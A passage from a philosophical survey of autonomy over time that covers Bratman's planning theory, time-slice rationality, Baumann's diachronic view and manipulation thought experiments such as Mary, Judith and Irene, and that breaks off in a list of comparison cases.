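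Nefsky and Tenenbaum object that this gets Clara's motive wrong. She chose the burrito because it would be delicious, but on Paul's account she eats it partly to keep her decisions effective. They also argue that giving people new reasons can be a way to control them. A robber who threatens to shoot gives his victim an excellent reason to hand over a wallet. Rational requirements can also be used to control people. Suppose a man refuses to do his neighbor's laundry because he is about to clean his whole house, and the neighbor then scatters dirty clothes on the man's floor and blocks the doors and windows. The neighbor has manipulated him, because consistency now requires him to wash the clothes or give up his plan.

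These comparisons are fair only if Clara at breakfast and Clara at noon are related as two different people are. Nefsky and Tenenbaum don't believe that they are. They argue that anyone who finds the problem troubling must be thinking of her in this way, and that new reasons and requirements won't solve the problem for someone who does.

### One person decides and acts

Nefsky and Tenenbaum answer that Clara acts autonomously at noon because she is the one who decided. They argue that the problem depends on two incompatible ideas of what an agent is. Clara can form an intention for herself to act on later only if she is the same agent at both times. Other people can persuade, pay or force her to have a burrito, but they cannot form her intention for her. Yet her decision can look like manipulation only if the woman at breakfast is a different agent from the woman at noon. The philosophers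 who discuss the problem accept that there is only one agent, so they should not find Clara's behavior puzzling. Phrases such as the "dead hand of the past", which Paul uses, make it easy to forget that Clara is a single agent.

On this view, a delay between decision and action makes no difference to autonomy. Every action takes time. Someone walking to the library has to keep intending to get there until she arrives, and she doesn't usually reconsider at every corner.

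Nefsky and Tenenbaum find no difficulty that arises only when there is a delay between deciding and acting. A woman who has resolved to spend the evening finishing a quilt may refuse to reconsider when her cousin suggests karaoke, for fear of talking herself into going. But someone who has just jumped into a cold, deep pool to retrieve her wedding ring may also refuse to think about whether to go on, although she has no earlier decision to protect. People can manipulate themselves in advance, for example by giving away all their ice cream, or on the spot, like a host who pours detergent over the scraps on his guests' plates while he is eating them, to make himself stop.

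These parallels are persuasive, but being the same person is not enough to explain why Clara is autonomous. Nefsky and Tenenbaum mention someone who suddenly decides to take up tai chi, just before a stray baseball knocks her unconscious. She wakes with no intention of taking it up and no memory of her decision. They say that if she later remembers the decision but none of her reasons, and signs up because of it, she is treating it much like an expert's advice. She is still the person who made the decision, but her intention did not last and then move her to act, as Clara's did.

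Even a lasting intention may not be enough for autonomy, since an unwilling addict who keeps his appointment with a dealer also acts on his own earlier intention. Nefsky and Tenenbaum allow for further conditions on autonomy, so their answer shows only that the passage of time adds no special obstacle to it.

### Leaving the thinking to an earlier time

Ferrero (2010), in *Decisions, Diachronic Autonomy & the Division of Deliberative Labor*, aims to explain how decisions can be effective without being manipulative. He starts from the fact that deliberation takes time and effort, and that people are better placed to deliberate at some times than at others. They can therefore divide the work of deliberating between times, much as colleagues divide work among themselves.

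Suppose a climber decides the night before, with a map and a forecast in front of her, to turn back at two o'clock wherever she is. At two she is exhausted and close to the summit. On Ferrero's view, her decision gives her what the philosopher Joseph Raz calls an exclusionary reason, which is a reason to leave certain other reasons out of account. In this case it excludes all the usual considerations for and against going on, so she simply turns back. She may rely on her decision when four conditions hold:

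- She was not irrational or weak-willed when she made it.
- She is in no better position to deliberate now than she was then.
- She made it from the standpoint she has now, with the same basic concerns and values.
- She can reasonably expect that she would reach the same conclusion now if she could deliberate as well as she could then.

The last two conditions protect her autonomy. She expects that she would agree with her decision if she were rested and had time to think, so she is not submitting to somebody else's view of what matters. Her longing for the summit cannot outweigh the exclusionary reason, but she can set that reason aside if its basis turns out to be faulty, for instance if she read the forecast for the wrong day. A decision therefore differs from a precommitment, such as paying a guide to drag her down, because she can cancel a decision by reconsidering it, without having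 to bribe or overpower anyone.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum reply that Clara's lunch doesn't meet these conditions. At noon she probably knows better than she did at breakfast what she would enjoy, and she may often change her mind about lunch when she reconsiders. She still seems perfectly autonomous if she follows her plan without reconsidering. It would also be fine for her to reconsider on the way, since that is no worse a use of her mind than humming a song.

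Ferrero can partly answer this. He presents his conditions as a standard that many everyday decisions fail to meet. He also accepts that we may act from mere psychological habit when we don't mind whether an action directly expresses our reasoning at the time. We would mind when signing a contract, though perhaps not when buying lunch. But this answer implies that Clara's walk to the restaurant is a substitute for autonomous action, and it doesn't seem to be one. Together, Ferrero's conditions explain when it is sensible to rely on an earlier decision more convincingly than they explain when doing so is autonomous.

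The condition about standpoints seems to bear directly on autonomy. A man who decided at eighteen to join the family firm may care about different things by thirty without ever having reconsidered the decision. His plan connects those twelve years, but it no longer expresses his standpoint. Nefsky and Tenenbaum likewise deny that people act autonomously when they have changed their minds about what matters but still act on their earlier views. A plan-structure view should therefore not count every lasting plan as contributing to a person's autonomy.

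### Trusting an earlier decision

When Marta spends months restoring her boat, we assume that the same woman does the work throughout and that her work is a single undertaking. Hinchman thinks a theory of self-governance over time mainly has to explain what makes the work a single undertaking, and that a theory of personal identity may not help with this. He takes Bratman to claim that there is a "metaphysical imperative" to maintain one's identity through time, and he doubts that there is one.

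Hinchman's explanation appeals to trust. When a person forms an intention, she invites her later self to rely on it without deliberating again. She can do this only if she can imagine looking back on the completed plan without regretting that she trusted herself. This regret differs from disappointment at how things turned out. If the burrito gives Clara food poisoning, she will be sorry she ate it, but it would be unfair for her to reproach herself for relying on her decision, because she could not have foreseen the illness.

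The idea of looking back from the end of a plan comes from Bratman. Hinchman revises it using the case of a woman who intends to join a cult that she knows will make her hate her parents. Before she joins, she plans to spend a week showing them how much she loves them. She fully expects to regret that week afterward, yet she has no trouble planning it. Hinchman concludes that the relevant regret belongs to a future she projects from the outlook behind her plan, whether or not she expects that future to be real.

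Hinchman is correcting Bratman, whom he reads as appealing to the regret a person expects to feel. But the change also makes self-deception easier, as Hinchman accepts. An addict on his way to a dealer can project a future in which he is glad he bought drugs just one more time. His plan can even be stable enough that fleeing from the dealer's door in fear would show weakness of will, although the plan goes against his resolution to quit. The plan is stable in this way only if the addict claims the action as his own, but that claim may be false.

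Hinchman's way of tying decisions to later actions should appeal to anyone who shares Franklin's doubts about basing authority on personal identity. But a person whose plan holds together in this way may still not be governing herself. Bratman's answer excludes the addict because it requires a person to govern herself at each time and to act together with herself across those times.

### Whether rationality makes demands across time

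Even if Clara is autonomous when she follows her decision, abandoning it might not be irrational. Bratman wants to show that dropping a plan for no reason is irrational on each occasion. He originally defended stable plans as useful to people who have limited time to think. Millgram compares this defense with the argument that we shouldn't lie because a policy of honesty has good results overall. If lying would clearly do more good this time, someone who cares only about results has no reason to follow the policy. Similarly, if reconsidering a plan would lead to a better choice this time, the general usefulness of stable plans is no reason to stick to it. Bratman therefore added that people care about governing themselves over time, which gives them a further reason to keep to their plans on each occasion.

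Tenenbaum doubts that an appeal to self-governance works for requirements across time as it does for those at a single time. A traveler who plans to spend Friday evening in both Paris and Rome has no clear standpoint to guide her. But a traveler who decides on Monday to go to Paris and on Tuesday, for no particular reason, decides to go to Rome instead has a clear standpoint on each day. Bratman replies that self-governance over time does support the basic norms of planning, but his case depends on the second traveler caring about more than having a clear standpoint each day.

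Philosophers who think of rationality as a set of requirements typically favor requirements that apply at a single time, as Altner (2021) notes in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*. *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* counts a requirement as irreducibly diachronic if someone could violate it without violating any requirement that applies at a single time.

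Ferrero asks the same question about two requirements of his own. The first concerns long activities. Someone who intends to spend a year building a house must believe that, as long as she can continue, she will keep approving of the project until it is finished. If she expects to lose interest by March, she must change that expectation or give up the intention. The second concerns intentions she already has. If she has little time to deliberate, and believes that she remembers an earlier intention correctly and that it is still well founded, she must keep it unless she forms another that she considers equally well supported.

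Both requirements are about time, but they seem to apply to her state of mind at one moment. She has both the expectation about March and the remembered intention now. If she has forgotten the intention, nothing requires her to form it again. Ferrero therefore suspects that there may be no irreducibly diachronic requirements, except possibly one not to forget. Bratman's requirement would be irreducibly diachronic, but Ferrero thinks it has the drawback of "practical conservatism", which favors whichever plan came first when the reasons don't settle the matter.

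In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden defends the more general view that the attitudes a person ought to have at a time don't depend directly on her attitudes at other times. He also claims that her beliefs about her own past or future attitudes should play the same role in her thinking as her beliefs about other people's attitudes.

Hedden describes a physicist, Fickle Frank, who adopts a new interpretation of quantum mechanics every few hours without learning anything new. At a conference in Frankfurt, physicists defend at least a dozen different interpretations. We are inclined to call only Frank irrational, which suggests that people have to agree with themselves over time in a way that they don't have to agree with others. Hedden thinks the difference is that the physicists at the conference probably have different evidence, whereas Frank's stays the same all day. On this view, people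 with the same evidence ought to have the same beliefs, and so should one person at different times if their evidence hasn't changed. Stable beliefs are then a by-product of believing at each moment what the evidence supports.

The paper covers only beliefs, but Hedden defends the same approach to rationality as a whole in his book *Reasons without Persons*. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses Carrie, who wants a degree but cannot settle on what to study. Hedden can explain what is wrong without comparing her attitudes at different times, because at any given moment she wants the degree and is undecided about a necessary means to it. This explanation doesn't work for the man who is completely set on medicine one day and on carpentry the next. If he doesn't see the changes coming, he may be rational every day.

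Podgorski (2016) replies to Hedden that even if our attitudes at one time don't have to fit our attitudes at another, there could still be requirements on processes that take time, such as reasoning. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), Hedden allows that there might be such requirements, provided they derive from more basic requirements that apply at a single time.

*Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one requirement over time, which is to fill in the details of partial plans. Marta's boat shows the idea's appeal. There may be no particular evening on which she has to work out where to buy timber, but if she never does, she has clearly gone wrong. Hedden could answer that she goes wrong only on the last evening when she could still order the timber in time.

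### What time-slice rationality would mean for autonomy

Hedden's thesis is about what a person ought to believe and intend. She can meet these requirements without directing her own life, which is what autonomy concerns. Suppose an exact duplicate of Clara came into existence just before noon, with the same apparent memory of breakfast. If Hedden is right, rationality would require the same things of both women. But only Clara would be carrying out a decision she had made, and we can count this toward her autonomy while still accepting time-slice rationality.

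Hedden's arguments are also hard to extend to autonomy. In one of them, a machine destroys a woman's body in New York and creates exact copies of her in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the original woman, but we can use each copy's evidence to work out what she ought to believe without settling that question. Suppose the original woman wrote half a novel and one of the copies finishes it. To decide whether the copy has carried out a project of her own from beginning to end, we have to know how she is related to the woman who began it. Perhaps it is enough that the intention passed from one to the other, but passing on an intention is still a relation to the past.

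Hedden also argues that rationality depends on what makes sense from a person's own perspective, and that her perspective consists of her present mental state. But whether someone governs depends on more than her perspective. A general who wrongly believes that his troops are following his orders may be thinking sensibly, but he is not commanding them.

If time-slice rationality is true, a person who is rational at each moment makes no further mistake by breaking with an earlier plan, so Bratman could not use self-governance to establish an irreducible requirement against doing so. He could keep a more modest claim about Daniel, who resolved to have only one glass of wine. Daniel has a reason to stop after one if he now cares about governing himself over time and now believes he made the resolution. But a man who only seemed to remember making the resolution would have an equally good reason.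 Anyone who thinks that autonomy consists entirely in having the attitudes one ought to have would also be pushed toward a snapshot theory.

Nefsky and Tenenbaum argue that even philosophers who believe in momentary agents cannot confine autonomy to a moment. A person acts autonomously only if her own judgments guide her, and both deliberation and guidance take time. This is a good objection to the view that autonomy depends only on a person's state at a single instant. But a defender of Frankfurt can extend that instant to the few minutes in which someone makes up her mind and acts, so the objection doesn't show that plans lasting for months matter to autonomy.

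### Being irrational and being less self-governing

Bratman holds both that it is irrational to drop a plan for no reason and that connected plans are part of self-governance over time. Tenenbaum's 2021 critique, Ferrero's doubts about irreducible requirements, and time-slice rationality all threaten the claim about rationality. So does Shemmer's more recent argument that self-governance cannot even explain why our plans should be consistent at a single time. But none of these objections shows that connected plans contribute nothing to autonomy. They could be part of autonomy even if dropping them is not irrational, just as staying in touch is part of friendship even though letting a friendship lapse need not be irrational.

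Millgram gives the example of a battalion commander who acts on orders. If the commander's plans are inconsistent, he makes the same mistake as anyone else who plans badly, but the mistake is hard to explain as a failure to govern himself, because others are running his life. His plans may also fit together perfectly throughout a campaign in which his superiors make all the important decisions. Connected plans are therefore not enough for self-governance, and Bratman would agree.

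Nefsky and Tenenbaum challenge the claim about autonomy more directly. In their example, a shopper who thinks a red shirt and a blue one equally good asks for the red, then the blue, then the red again, then the blue. She is indecisive, but she keeps a single point of view throughout, that it doesn't matter which shirt she buys. The same is true if she goes out for lunch before switching. Nefsky and Tenenbaum conclude that changing plans doesn't undermine a person's autonomy as long as the same outlook supports each decision. If they are right, autonomy over time may require continuity in a person's values but not in her plans.

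This is convincing about shirts, where little depends on keeping to one choice. It is less convincing about a man who spends ten years moving back and forth between medical school and carpentry because he values them equally. His values support each change but don't determine how he will spend the decade, and he never keeps a plan long enough to determine it himself. Nefsky and Tenenbaum could reply that he is directing his life, only indecisively. Perhaps he is directing it at every step, but a woman with the same values who completes either training has done more to determine how those ten years go. She seems to have governed her life more than he has, even if neither has been irrational.

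## Autonomy as a feature of a whole way of living

When we say that a woman has governed ten years of her life, we may mean only that she was autonomous at most moments in that time. Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, calls such theories additive because they treat autonomy over time as a sum of autonomous moments. He prefers the view that autonomy is essentially diachronic, meaning that it belongs to a person's way of living over a period and does not depend on any single moment alone.

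Baumann suggests that trust and friendship are also features of a whole way of living. If two strangers on a train happen to behave for one minute exactly as old friends would, they are not friends for that minute, so a long friendship is not a sum of very short ones.

Additive theorists may also have to look at long periods, but only to gather evidence about a person's state at a particular time. Similarly, a doctor might observe a patient for a week to find out whether she had an infection on the first day. What happens later in the week is evidence about whether she had it then, but isn't part of having it then. An additive theorist may likewise follow someone for months to find out how firmly she held her values at the start, whereas for Baumann those months are part of what makes her autonomous.

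Bratman's account of self-governance over time requires links between moments, so it is not additive. But it still assumes that a person can govern herself during a short interval considered alone.

Baumann intends the concept as an ideal for people who want to lead a life of their own, not as a test of when others may interfere with a decision. A surgeon who must decide this afternoon whether to respect a patient's refusal cannot wait to see how the rest of the patient's life goes. An additive theory may serve the surgeon well even if a diachronic one describes the ideal better.

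### The unemployed woman and competitive Peter

Baumann directs his first example at the philosopher Marina Oshana, who thinks that autonomy depends partly on a person's social position. On her account, an autonomous person needs adequate options and enough material resources, among other things. She must also be able to pursue goals that people with power over her dislike, without serious risk of reprisal. A person is autonomous over a period if she is in such a position throughout it.

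Suppose a woman loses her job and no longer has these resources. On Oshana's theory, she is not autonomous while this lasts. But suppose she adapts inventively to having very little money and finds ways to support herself without depending on anyone's goodwill. Baumann thinks it would be odd to say she lacks autonomy during these months, since the way she manages them shows a good deal of it.

Oshana could reply that the woman is skillfully regaining her autonomy but does not have it yet, much as a prisoner digging a tunnel is not yet free. Baumann partly agrees, since he accepts that nobody can stay autonomous in such circumstances forever. In his view, people need lasting relationships to imagine alternatives or stand up to those around them. Presumably these skills decay if the relationships are missing for too long.

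The example is better evidence against Oshana's social conditions than against the additive view. An additive theorist could say that autonomy consists in having the skills, and that the woman has them every day she is out of work. Baumann answers that we cannot establish at a single time whether someone has such skills, because the skills extend over time. But someone can have a skill at a single moment even if using it takes longer. A sleeping pianist, for example, still has the ability to play a half-hour sonata.

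Baumann's argument is stronger if autonomy consists in using these skills. Two unemployed women might be equally resourceful, but one spends the year putting her life in order while the other lets hers drift. Only the first has led a life of her own that year, but the difference may not show on a given afternoon, when both may be sitting at their kitchen tables doing nothing.

The second example concerns Christman's test, on which a trait is a person's own if he would not feel alienated from it if he reflected on how it arose. Peter feels deeply alienated from his strong urge to compete. He then takes a new job where people value competitiveness highly, and the alienation suddenly fades. He cannot fully explain why, but he now enjoys competing. Baumann stipulates that nothing impairs Peter's reflection and that his view of himself is steady before and after the change. By Christman's test,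 Peter becomes autonomous with regard to his competitiveness only after the change.

Baumann objects that we also need to know how Peter came to change his mind. If he did so by luck, or merely by adapting to his surroundings, he is not autonomous in the relevant sense, even if he knows how they influence him and doesn't mind. The case would be different if his colleagues' encouragement had led him to look at himself afresh and he could have resisted it to stay true to himself. Baumann concludes that a theory must allow that people can change autonomously and can also resist those around them.

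### Whether Peter's case brings causal history back in

When we ask how Peter came to change his mind, we are asking about causes, as historical theorists do. We can test whether Baumann's view is historical by comparing two versions of the story. In one, Peter's alienation simply fades. In the other, he spends his first months in the job talking to colleagues and trying out open competition, and he decides that he had been ashamed of something harmless. From then on, the two Peters have the same attitudes and abilities and lead the same life. If only the second Peter is autonomous in enjoying competition, then his autonomy depends on what first caused this enjoyment, which is a historical condition.

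It is a limited one, however, since Baumann does not ask where Peter's competitiveness came from or how he learned to reflect on it. His view seems historical about changes of mind but not about where a person starts. This combination is fairly natural, because people have no say in where they start but can take part in how they change.

The case would look different on a plan-structure view. On this view, it can count in the second Peter's favor that he set out to decide what he thought of his ambition and did so, because this was a small project that he carried through. But luck as such cannot count against the first Peter. Whether anything is wrong with his change depends on what he had planned. Suppose he had resolved years ago never to treat colleagues as rivals, and had turned down a job in sales for this reason. If he now just stops keeping the resolution, he has broken with his policy,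 whatever caused him to stop.

If Peter only disliked being competitive and never had a policy about it, his dislike has gone away much as a fear of dogs might. Losing a fear by luck doesn't seem to make anyone less in charge of his life. Baumann's verdict is more convincing when the trait is central to how a person lives, but that person will usually have plans and policies that involve it.

The philosopher Joel Anderson, whom Baumann cites, argues that we can distinguish changing one's mind from betraying oneself only if we consider how people account for their actions to others. We might then ask what Peter could say to an old friend who remembers how he used to talk about rivalry. This would shift attention from the cause of the change to how Peter deals with it afterward. But the first Peter might make up an answer as good as the second Peter's true one, so anyone who shares Baumann's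 intuition would probably still want to know what really happened.

### Theories that consider more than the present

Gerald Dworkin, whose early theory resembled Frankfurt's, later wrote that autonomy "evaluates a whole way of living one's life" and that we can assess it only over extended portions of a life. Baumann quotes this remark as fitting his own view. But an additive theorist could accept it too, since adding up the moments of a life also requires looking at extended portions of it.

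Diana Meyers distinguishes episodic autonomy, which concerns single decisions or desires, from programmatic autonomy, which concerns a person's way of living. A man might choose for himself every concert he attends and every meal he cooks, yet never consider whether he wants to spend his life in his parents' town. He would have much episodic autonomy but little programmatic autonomy. According to Baumann, Meyers does not say whether programmatic autonomy is essentially diachronic.

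Christman moved toward a diachronic view in his 2009 book. According to Baumann, he reasoned that if autonomy is government by one's authentic self, and selves exist only over time, then autonomy also has a temporal element. Baumann notes that someone could accept the claim about selves and still hold that autonomy is a matter of single moments. For example, a country exists over centuries, but whether it is at war can be a fact about a single day.

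Christman's view also keeps its historical condition, so two people could have the same plans, connected in the same way over the same years, and still differ in autonomy because only one would repudiate how she came to have them. Christman therefore takes more than a single moment into account, but he does not hold a plan-structure view.

According to Walsh (2023), in *Substantive or Procedural Autonomy*, Christman also asks whether a choice fits into "a coherent and acceptable self-narrative". Walsh worries that this demands too much coherence. Her example is Huda, who came to the United States as a small child and feels at home in two cultures with opposed ideas about marriage. Huda tries out parts of both, sometimes resents the choice she faces, and finally enters an arranged marriage that also satisfies her wish for romance. Walsh thinks Huda's struggle with her choices shows a high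 degree of autonomy, even though they may look incoherent along the way. Christman denies that his test is so strict, since a person can fail to endorse something wholeheartedly without being alienated from it.

Walsh proposes examining a choice at many points on a timeline, from when a person first makes it to her later life with it. At each point we ask whether she is competent and whether she can engage with perspectives other than her own. A student who has chosen to major in nursing may pass both tests today. But when she was a girl, her family applauded her for helping with a sick sibling and her guidance counselor steered her toward nursing, so she may have been less autonomous when she first had the idea. Walsh concludes that the autonomy of the student's present choice is a matter of degree, not that the choice lacks autonomy.

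This theory covers a long period and gives weight to origins, but it is close to an additive one because it applies the same two tests repeatedly and specifies little about how the moments must be related. Suppose the student chose nursing last year, switched to law in the spring and now wants to be a nurse after all, each time competently and after listening to other people. She could pass both tests at every point, even though she never carries out any of her decisions.

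### Keeping an attitude

Historical theorists usually concentrate on how people acquire their attitudes. Steven Weimer, who accepts a historical theory himself, argues in *Beyond History* that people must also keep them autonomously. He starts with an example of Mele's, in which a researcher named Alice deliberately makes herself addicted to heroin to study the experience. She acquires her craving autonomously. But when the experiment proves more dangerous than she expected, she judges it best to get rid of the craving and finds she cannot. She then no longer has it autonomously.

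Mele once suggested that a person keeps a desire autonomously only if he either could shed it or does not rationally judge that he should. The second possibility covers Martin Luther, who is supposed to have declared that he could do no other than stand by his beliefs. His inability to give them up doesn't seem to count against his autonomy, because he saw no reason to do so.

Weimer thinks this requirement is too weak. He imagines a second researcher who has enough willpower to give up heroin if she ever decided to, but whose craving prevents her from seriously considering it, so she is as stuck as Alice. He concludes that a person must also be able to recognize when new circumstances call for reconsideration, and to reconsider rationally. Suppose someone had shown Luther reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had recently inserted the biblical passages Luther relied on. If Luther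 had been unable to take this in, we might doubt that he still held his views autonomously.

Weimer adds this requirement to a condition about origins. The requirement itself is not about origins, so a plan-structure view could adopt it without becoming historical. It would help such a view with the case of the man who joined the family firm at eighteen and has never reconsidered, since his plan connects many years of his life whether or not he can still question it. But the requirement does not make a theory essentially diachronic, because a person could meet it separately at each moment.

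### Coherence at a single time

Some theories that seem to concern a whole life require only that a person's attitudes fit together now. Matheson describes one that Laura Ekstrom proposed in 1993. Ekstrom uses "preference" to mean a desire that a person forms in searching for what is good, as they conceive it. A preference is truly the person's own if it is consistent with their other preferences and the preferences support one another. Together, these preferences make up what Ekstrom calls the person's character system.

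Ekstrom's character system contains only the preferences a person has at a particular time, though we usually think of character as something that takes years to develop. The man who is set on medicine on odd days and carpentry on even days could therefore have a coherent character system every day. The theory may not be entirely ahistorical, since its definition of a preference mentions how the desire was formed, but it does not require one day's preferences to cohere with the next day's.

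Matheson rejects Ekstrom's theory as a model for moral responsibility because it cannot account for ambivalence. Someone may have a preference for giving to charity and another for not giving, and be responsible whichever one she acts on. But the two preferences are inconsistent, so on Ekstrom's theory at least one would not be her own. Matheson's condition allows such conflicts, as long as an ideal narrator could tell an intelligible story about the action.

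His condition sounds even more temporal than Ekstrom's, since the narrator draws on the person's memories and plans. But only the memories and plans she has now count. Matheson adds that the memories can be false. If you wrongly remember a friend saying he dislikes carrots, that memory explains why you don't serve him any just as well as a true one would. Similarly, a plan counts whether or not the person ever carries it out.

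Matheson compares a responsible person to a cake. Making a cake normally takes mixing and baking, but a god could create one in an instant. In the same way, someone like Mele's Athena could be responsible for her first action. She could even care about something if she existed for only a moment, provided that she would have gone on caring. This is plausible for responsibility. But if autonomy is a feature of how someone lives over time, it is more like a forty-year marriage, which no god could create in an instant.

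### Whether connected plans make a life too rigid

If plans that connect over many years contribute to autonomy, people who never change may seem the most autonomous of all. Baumann raised this objection to Bratman's theory at a workshop in 2007, arguing that it treats people who are "caught up in themselves" as models of autonomy. Bratman replied that Baumann was really talking about thoughtfulness. This reply has some merit, since a man who listens to nobody and keeps every policy he made at twenty may be running his own life, though not very well. But if he could not change his policies even when he had excellent reason to, Weimer's requirement explains why we should doubt that he is still running it.

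In *Segmented Agency*, the essay about the Jewish academic in 1930s Germany, Millgram (2013) makes a more general objection. He argues that human beings survive by specializing, often in one social role after another. Someone might be a philosopher for some years, then a party journalist, then a media consultant. Each role has its own goals and standards, many of which are useless outside it. A person's policies hold her life together within a role, but usually no plan or policy connects one role to the next.

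Millgram allows for exceptions, such as a man whose settled policy is to be professional at work and relaxed at home, and who switches on his way home. But many changes are impossible to foresee. Philosophers tend to respond to his examples by inventing a policy that would have covered them. He answers that even if every surprise has a suitable policy, there may be no one policy that suits them all, just as every lock may have a key without any one key opening them all. Policies that seem to cover everything, such as stopping to look and listen in an emergency, are good advice only some of the time.

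People therefore sometimes discover that they were what Millgram calls "wrong all the way down", even about what would be a good reason to change their minds. He argues that, on a theory like Bratman's, this can only be something that happens to a person, not something she does. Yet giving up the standards of a profession, without any policy for when to do so, may be her most difficult and admirable act of self-government.

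Millgram also questions Bratman's requirement that a person be satisfied with her policies, meaning roughly that they do not conflict. Someone who has just changed her life still has most of her old habits and has to keep reminding herself that she no longer lives by them. Her old and new policies conflict for a while, and this seems to be a healthy part of changing. Bratman could accept this and say that she governs herself less fully during the transition than she will afterward, but Millgram thinks people are most clearly thinking for themselves during such transitions.

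In *Against Narrativity*, Galen Strawson raises a different doubt, about people who do not experience their lives as a story. He calls a person Episodic if she has little or no sense that her present self was there in the more distant past or will be there in the more distant future. She knows that she is the same human being, and her memory may be excellent. Strawson quotes the novelist Henry James, who felt that one of his early books was the work of another person, a rich relation who let him claim "a shy fourth cousinship". Strawson says that he is fairly Episodic himself, and that such a life can be as thoughtful and loyal as any other. He adds that the past can shape the present without our remembering it, as years of practice shape a musician's playing.

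*Spectator to One's Own Life* replies that such a life would probably be psychologically fragmented and would certainly lack the capacity for integrity. The second claim seems too strong. An Episodic woman can keep a promise she made ten years ago because she knows that she, the human being, made it, even if she does not feel that her present self was there.

Strawson's argument is a problem for theories that require people to see their lives as narratives, which may include Christman's. It is less of a problem for Bratman, who does not make narrative the basis of self-governance. Strawson's list of probable Episodics includes Iris Murdoch, who wrote long novels. To finish one, she had to build on what she had decided months before, but she didn't have to see her life as a story. Still, Strawson says he has no great concern for his future, and someone like that may make few long-term plans.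 Such a person could govern her weeks and months very well without governing any decade as a whole, and she might not feel that she lacked anything.

### How much room higher plans leave for change

The usual reply to the charge of rigidity is that a person can change her more specific plans while keeping a higher one, as Bratman's law student does when she changes her area of law but still works toward her degree. Millgram grants part of this, accepting that people can use some of their policies to revise others and might eventually replace all of them, like sailors who rebuild a ship at sea one plank at a time. A nurse may become a union organizer to get better care for her patients, and later a politician to get better laws for unions. She may end up with none of the plans she began with, but she made each change because of a plan she had at the time.

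People can also be ready to reconsider without knowing in advance what would make them do so. The philosopher Richard Arneson, whom *Beyond History* discusses, thinks that an autonomous person chooses a plan of life and remains disposed to review it if disturbing or unexpected evidence appears. If she never encounters such evidence, she can keep the same plan all her life without being rigid. This disposition is not a policy with a list of triggers, so Millgram's argument that no policy covers every surprise does not count directly against it.

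The reply is harder to defend when the change is sudden and complete. Suppose the German academic leaves even though all his plans call for him to stay. On Bratman's view, he has merely been lucky, because no plan-like intention guided him. The review of *Rational and Social Agency* points out that Millgram does not explain how to tell lucky moves from self-governed ones. Millgram admits that he has no full account of how guidance by signals such as boredom or disappointment amounts to self-government.

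The academic seems to govern himself if he leaves because he has understood what is happening around him, but not if he leaves on a whim that happens to save his life. If so, the cause of his change of mind matters, as Baumann thinks it does in Peter's case. A plan-structure view can avoid this conclusion only by counting both departures merely as breaks between plans.

Many changes are less extreme, and Bratman's rule about avoidable breaks is fairly lenient about them. Suppose a physicist loses all interest in her work after twelve years and opens a bakery. She could not have stayed in physics and still governed herself at each step, so the rule does not count leaving against her. She may govern herself throughout each career, even if no plan connects the two. If she could happily have stayed, leaving would probably count as a small loss.

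A plan-structure view therefore does not require anyone to have a single plan for life. But it gives little basis for judging how well the physicist handled the months between the laboratory and the bakery, when her old plans had lapsed and she had not yet made new ones. Anyone who thinks of autonomy as a feature of a whole way of living will want an account that covers those months too.

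## What the theories say about manipulated and suddenly changed people

Manipulation cases differ from that of the physicist who loses interest in her work because someone intends the change. Historical theorists treat such cases as their best evidence that origins matter. Bratman questioned this evidence in 2000, in a journal symposium on a book by Fischer and Ravizza. The debate was about moral responsibility, but most of the arguments also apply to autonomy.

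### The surgeon, Mary and Judith

Bratman thinks that manipulation cases refute only a "mere time-slice mesh", and that a richer condition might be enough. In his example, a neurosurgeon secretly gives a man a hierarchy of desires that is also strongly responsive to reasons. Roughly, the hierarchy would not last if the man came to see good reasons against it. Bratman thinks the neurosurgeon may therefore have created a responsible agent.

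This example does not depend on Bratman's planning theory. The patient need not have any plan connecting his life before and after the operation, and a person can be ready to respond to reasons at a single moment. Defenders of snapshot theories could welcome the example, since it suggests that manipulation cases refute only snapshot theories with too few conditions. An argument for a plan-structure view has to consider other moments too.

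Fischer and Ravizza answer that the patient is not responsible, "at least not at first". He might become responsible soon afterward by taking responsibility for his new way of making choices, perhaps after finding out about the surgery and accepting the result. They admit that this is hard to argue for, and that small changes in the description of such a case can alter people's judgments. They therefore turn to Mary, whose view of abortion a surgeon secretly reverses, because changing a central value may bring out their intuition better. They think her choices are not her own, though they find it hard to say in what sense.

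Fischer and Ravizza also disagree with Bratman about Judith, a peaceful woman in whom scientists implant a strong urge to hit a friend who has met her for coffee. She would resist the urge only in extreme circumstances, such as when resisting would save the earth from nuclear annihilation. Bratman thinks someone who gives in to a resistible urge shows "culpable irresponsibility" and is not exempt from responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza find this too severe because Judith had always abhorred violence.

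In the same article they discuss Mele's example of Fred, who is so afraid of leaving home that he has not gone out for ten years. He misses his daughter's wedding, though he would run outside if his house caught fire. They hold Fred responsible for missing the wedding, although they would not blame him, whereas they think Judith is not even responsible. Both would act differently only under extreme pressure, so the difference must lie in how each acquired the motive. This explanation will satisfy people who already believe that origins matter, but it gives others no reason to believe so.

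Bratman also asks what Judith has failed to take responsibility for, since she still makes choices by practical reasoning, as she always has. Fischer and Ravizza have to say that reasoning with an implanted desire is a different psychological mechanism, and they concede that they have no worked-out theory for telling mechanisms apart. Their answer is plausible when the interference is as drastic as in Judith's case, but when it is slight, it is much harder to say whether the person is still reasoning in her old way.

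Neither side claims to have settled the dispute. Bratman thinks the answer may depend on what reasons are. Fischer and Ravizza allow that Mary and Judith could become responsible later, so even on their theory a bad origin need not disqualify an attitude forever. Whether it does depends on what the person later does with the attitude.

### Five cases compared

Mary and Judith each have a strange new motive that also breaks with the lives they had led. To find out which of these facts matters, we need cases in which they occur separately:

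- **Beth on the first morning** has just woken with Ann's values, after the dean's brainwashers erased her own competing ones.
- **Beth ten years later** has written two books and arranged her life around philosophy. She never learned what happened.
- **Irene** is the victim of slow steering. At twenty-five she plans to spend her career helping tenants, and she starts by defending them in court. Her uncle wants her to run his property company one day. Whenever one of her jobs ends and she thinks two new ones equally good for her purpose, he uses subliminal messages to make one slightly more appealing. She moves to a housing association, then to a firm that builds cheap homes, and at forty to her uncle's company, where she hopes to improve conditions for thousands of people. Each plan develops the one before it, but at twenty-five she would have been appalled to learn where she would end up.
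- **Simon** is a version of a religious convert whom Cyr discusses, following the philosopher Nomy Arpaly. He has swindled pensioners for twenty years, suddenly sees the light, and starts paying the money back. Nobody arranged his conversion.
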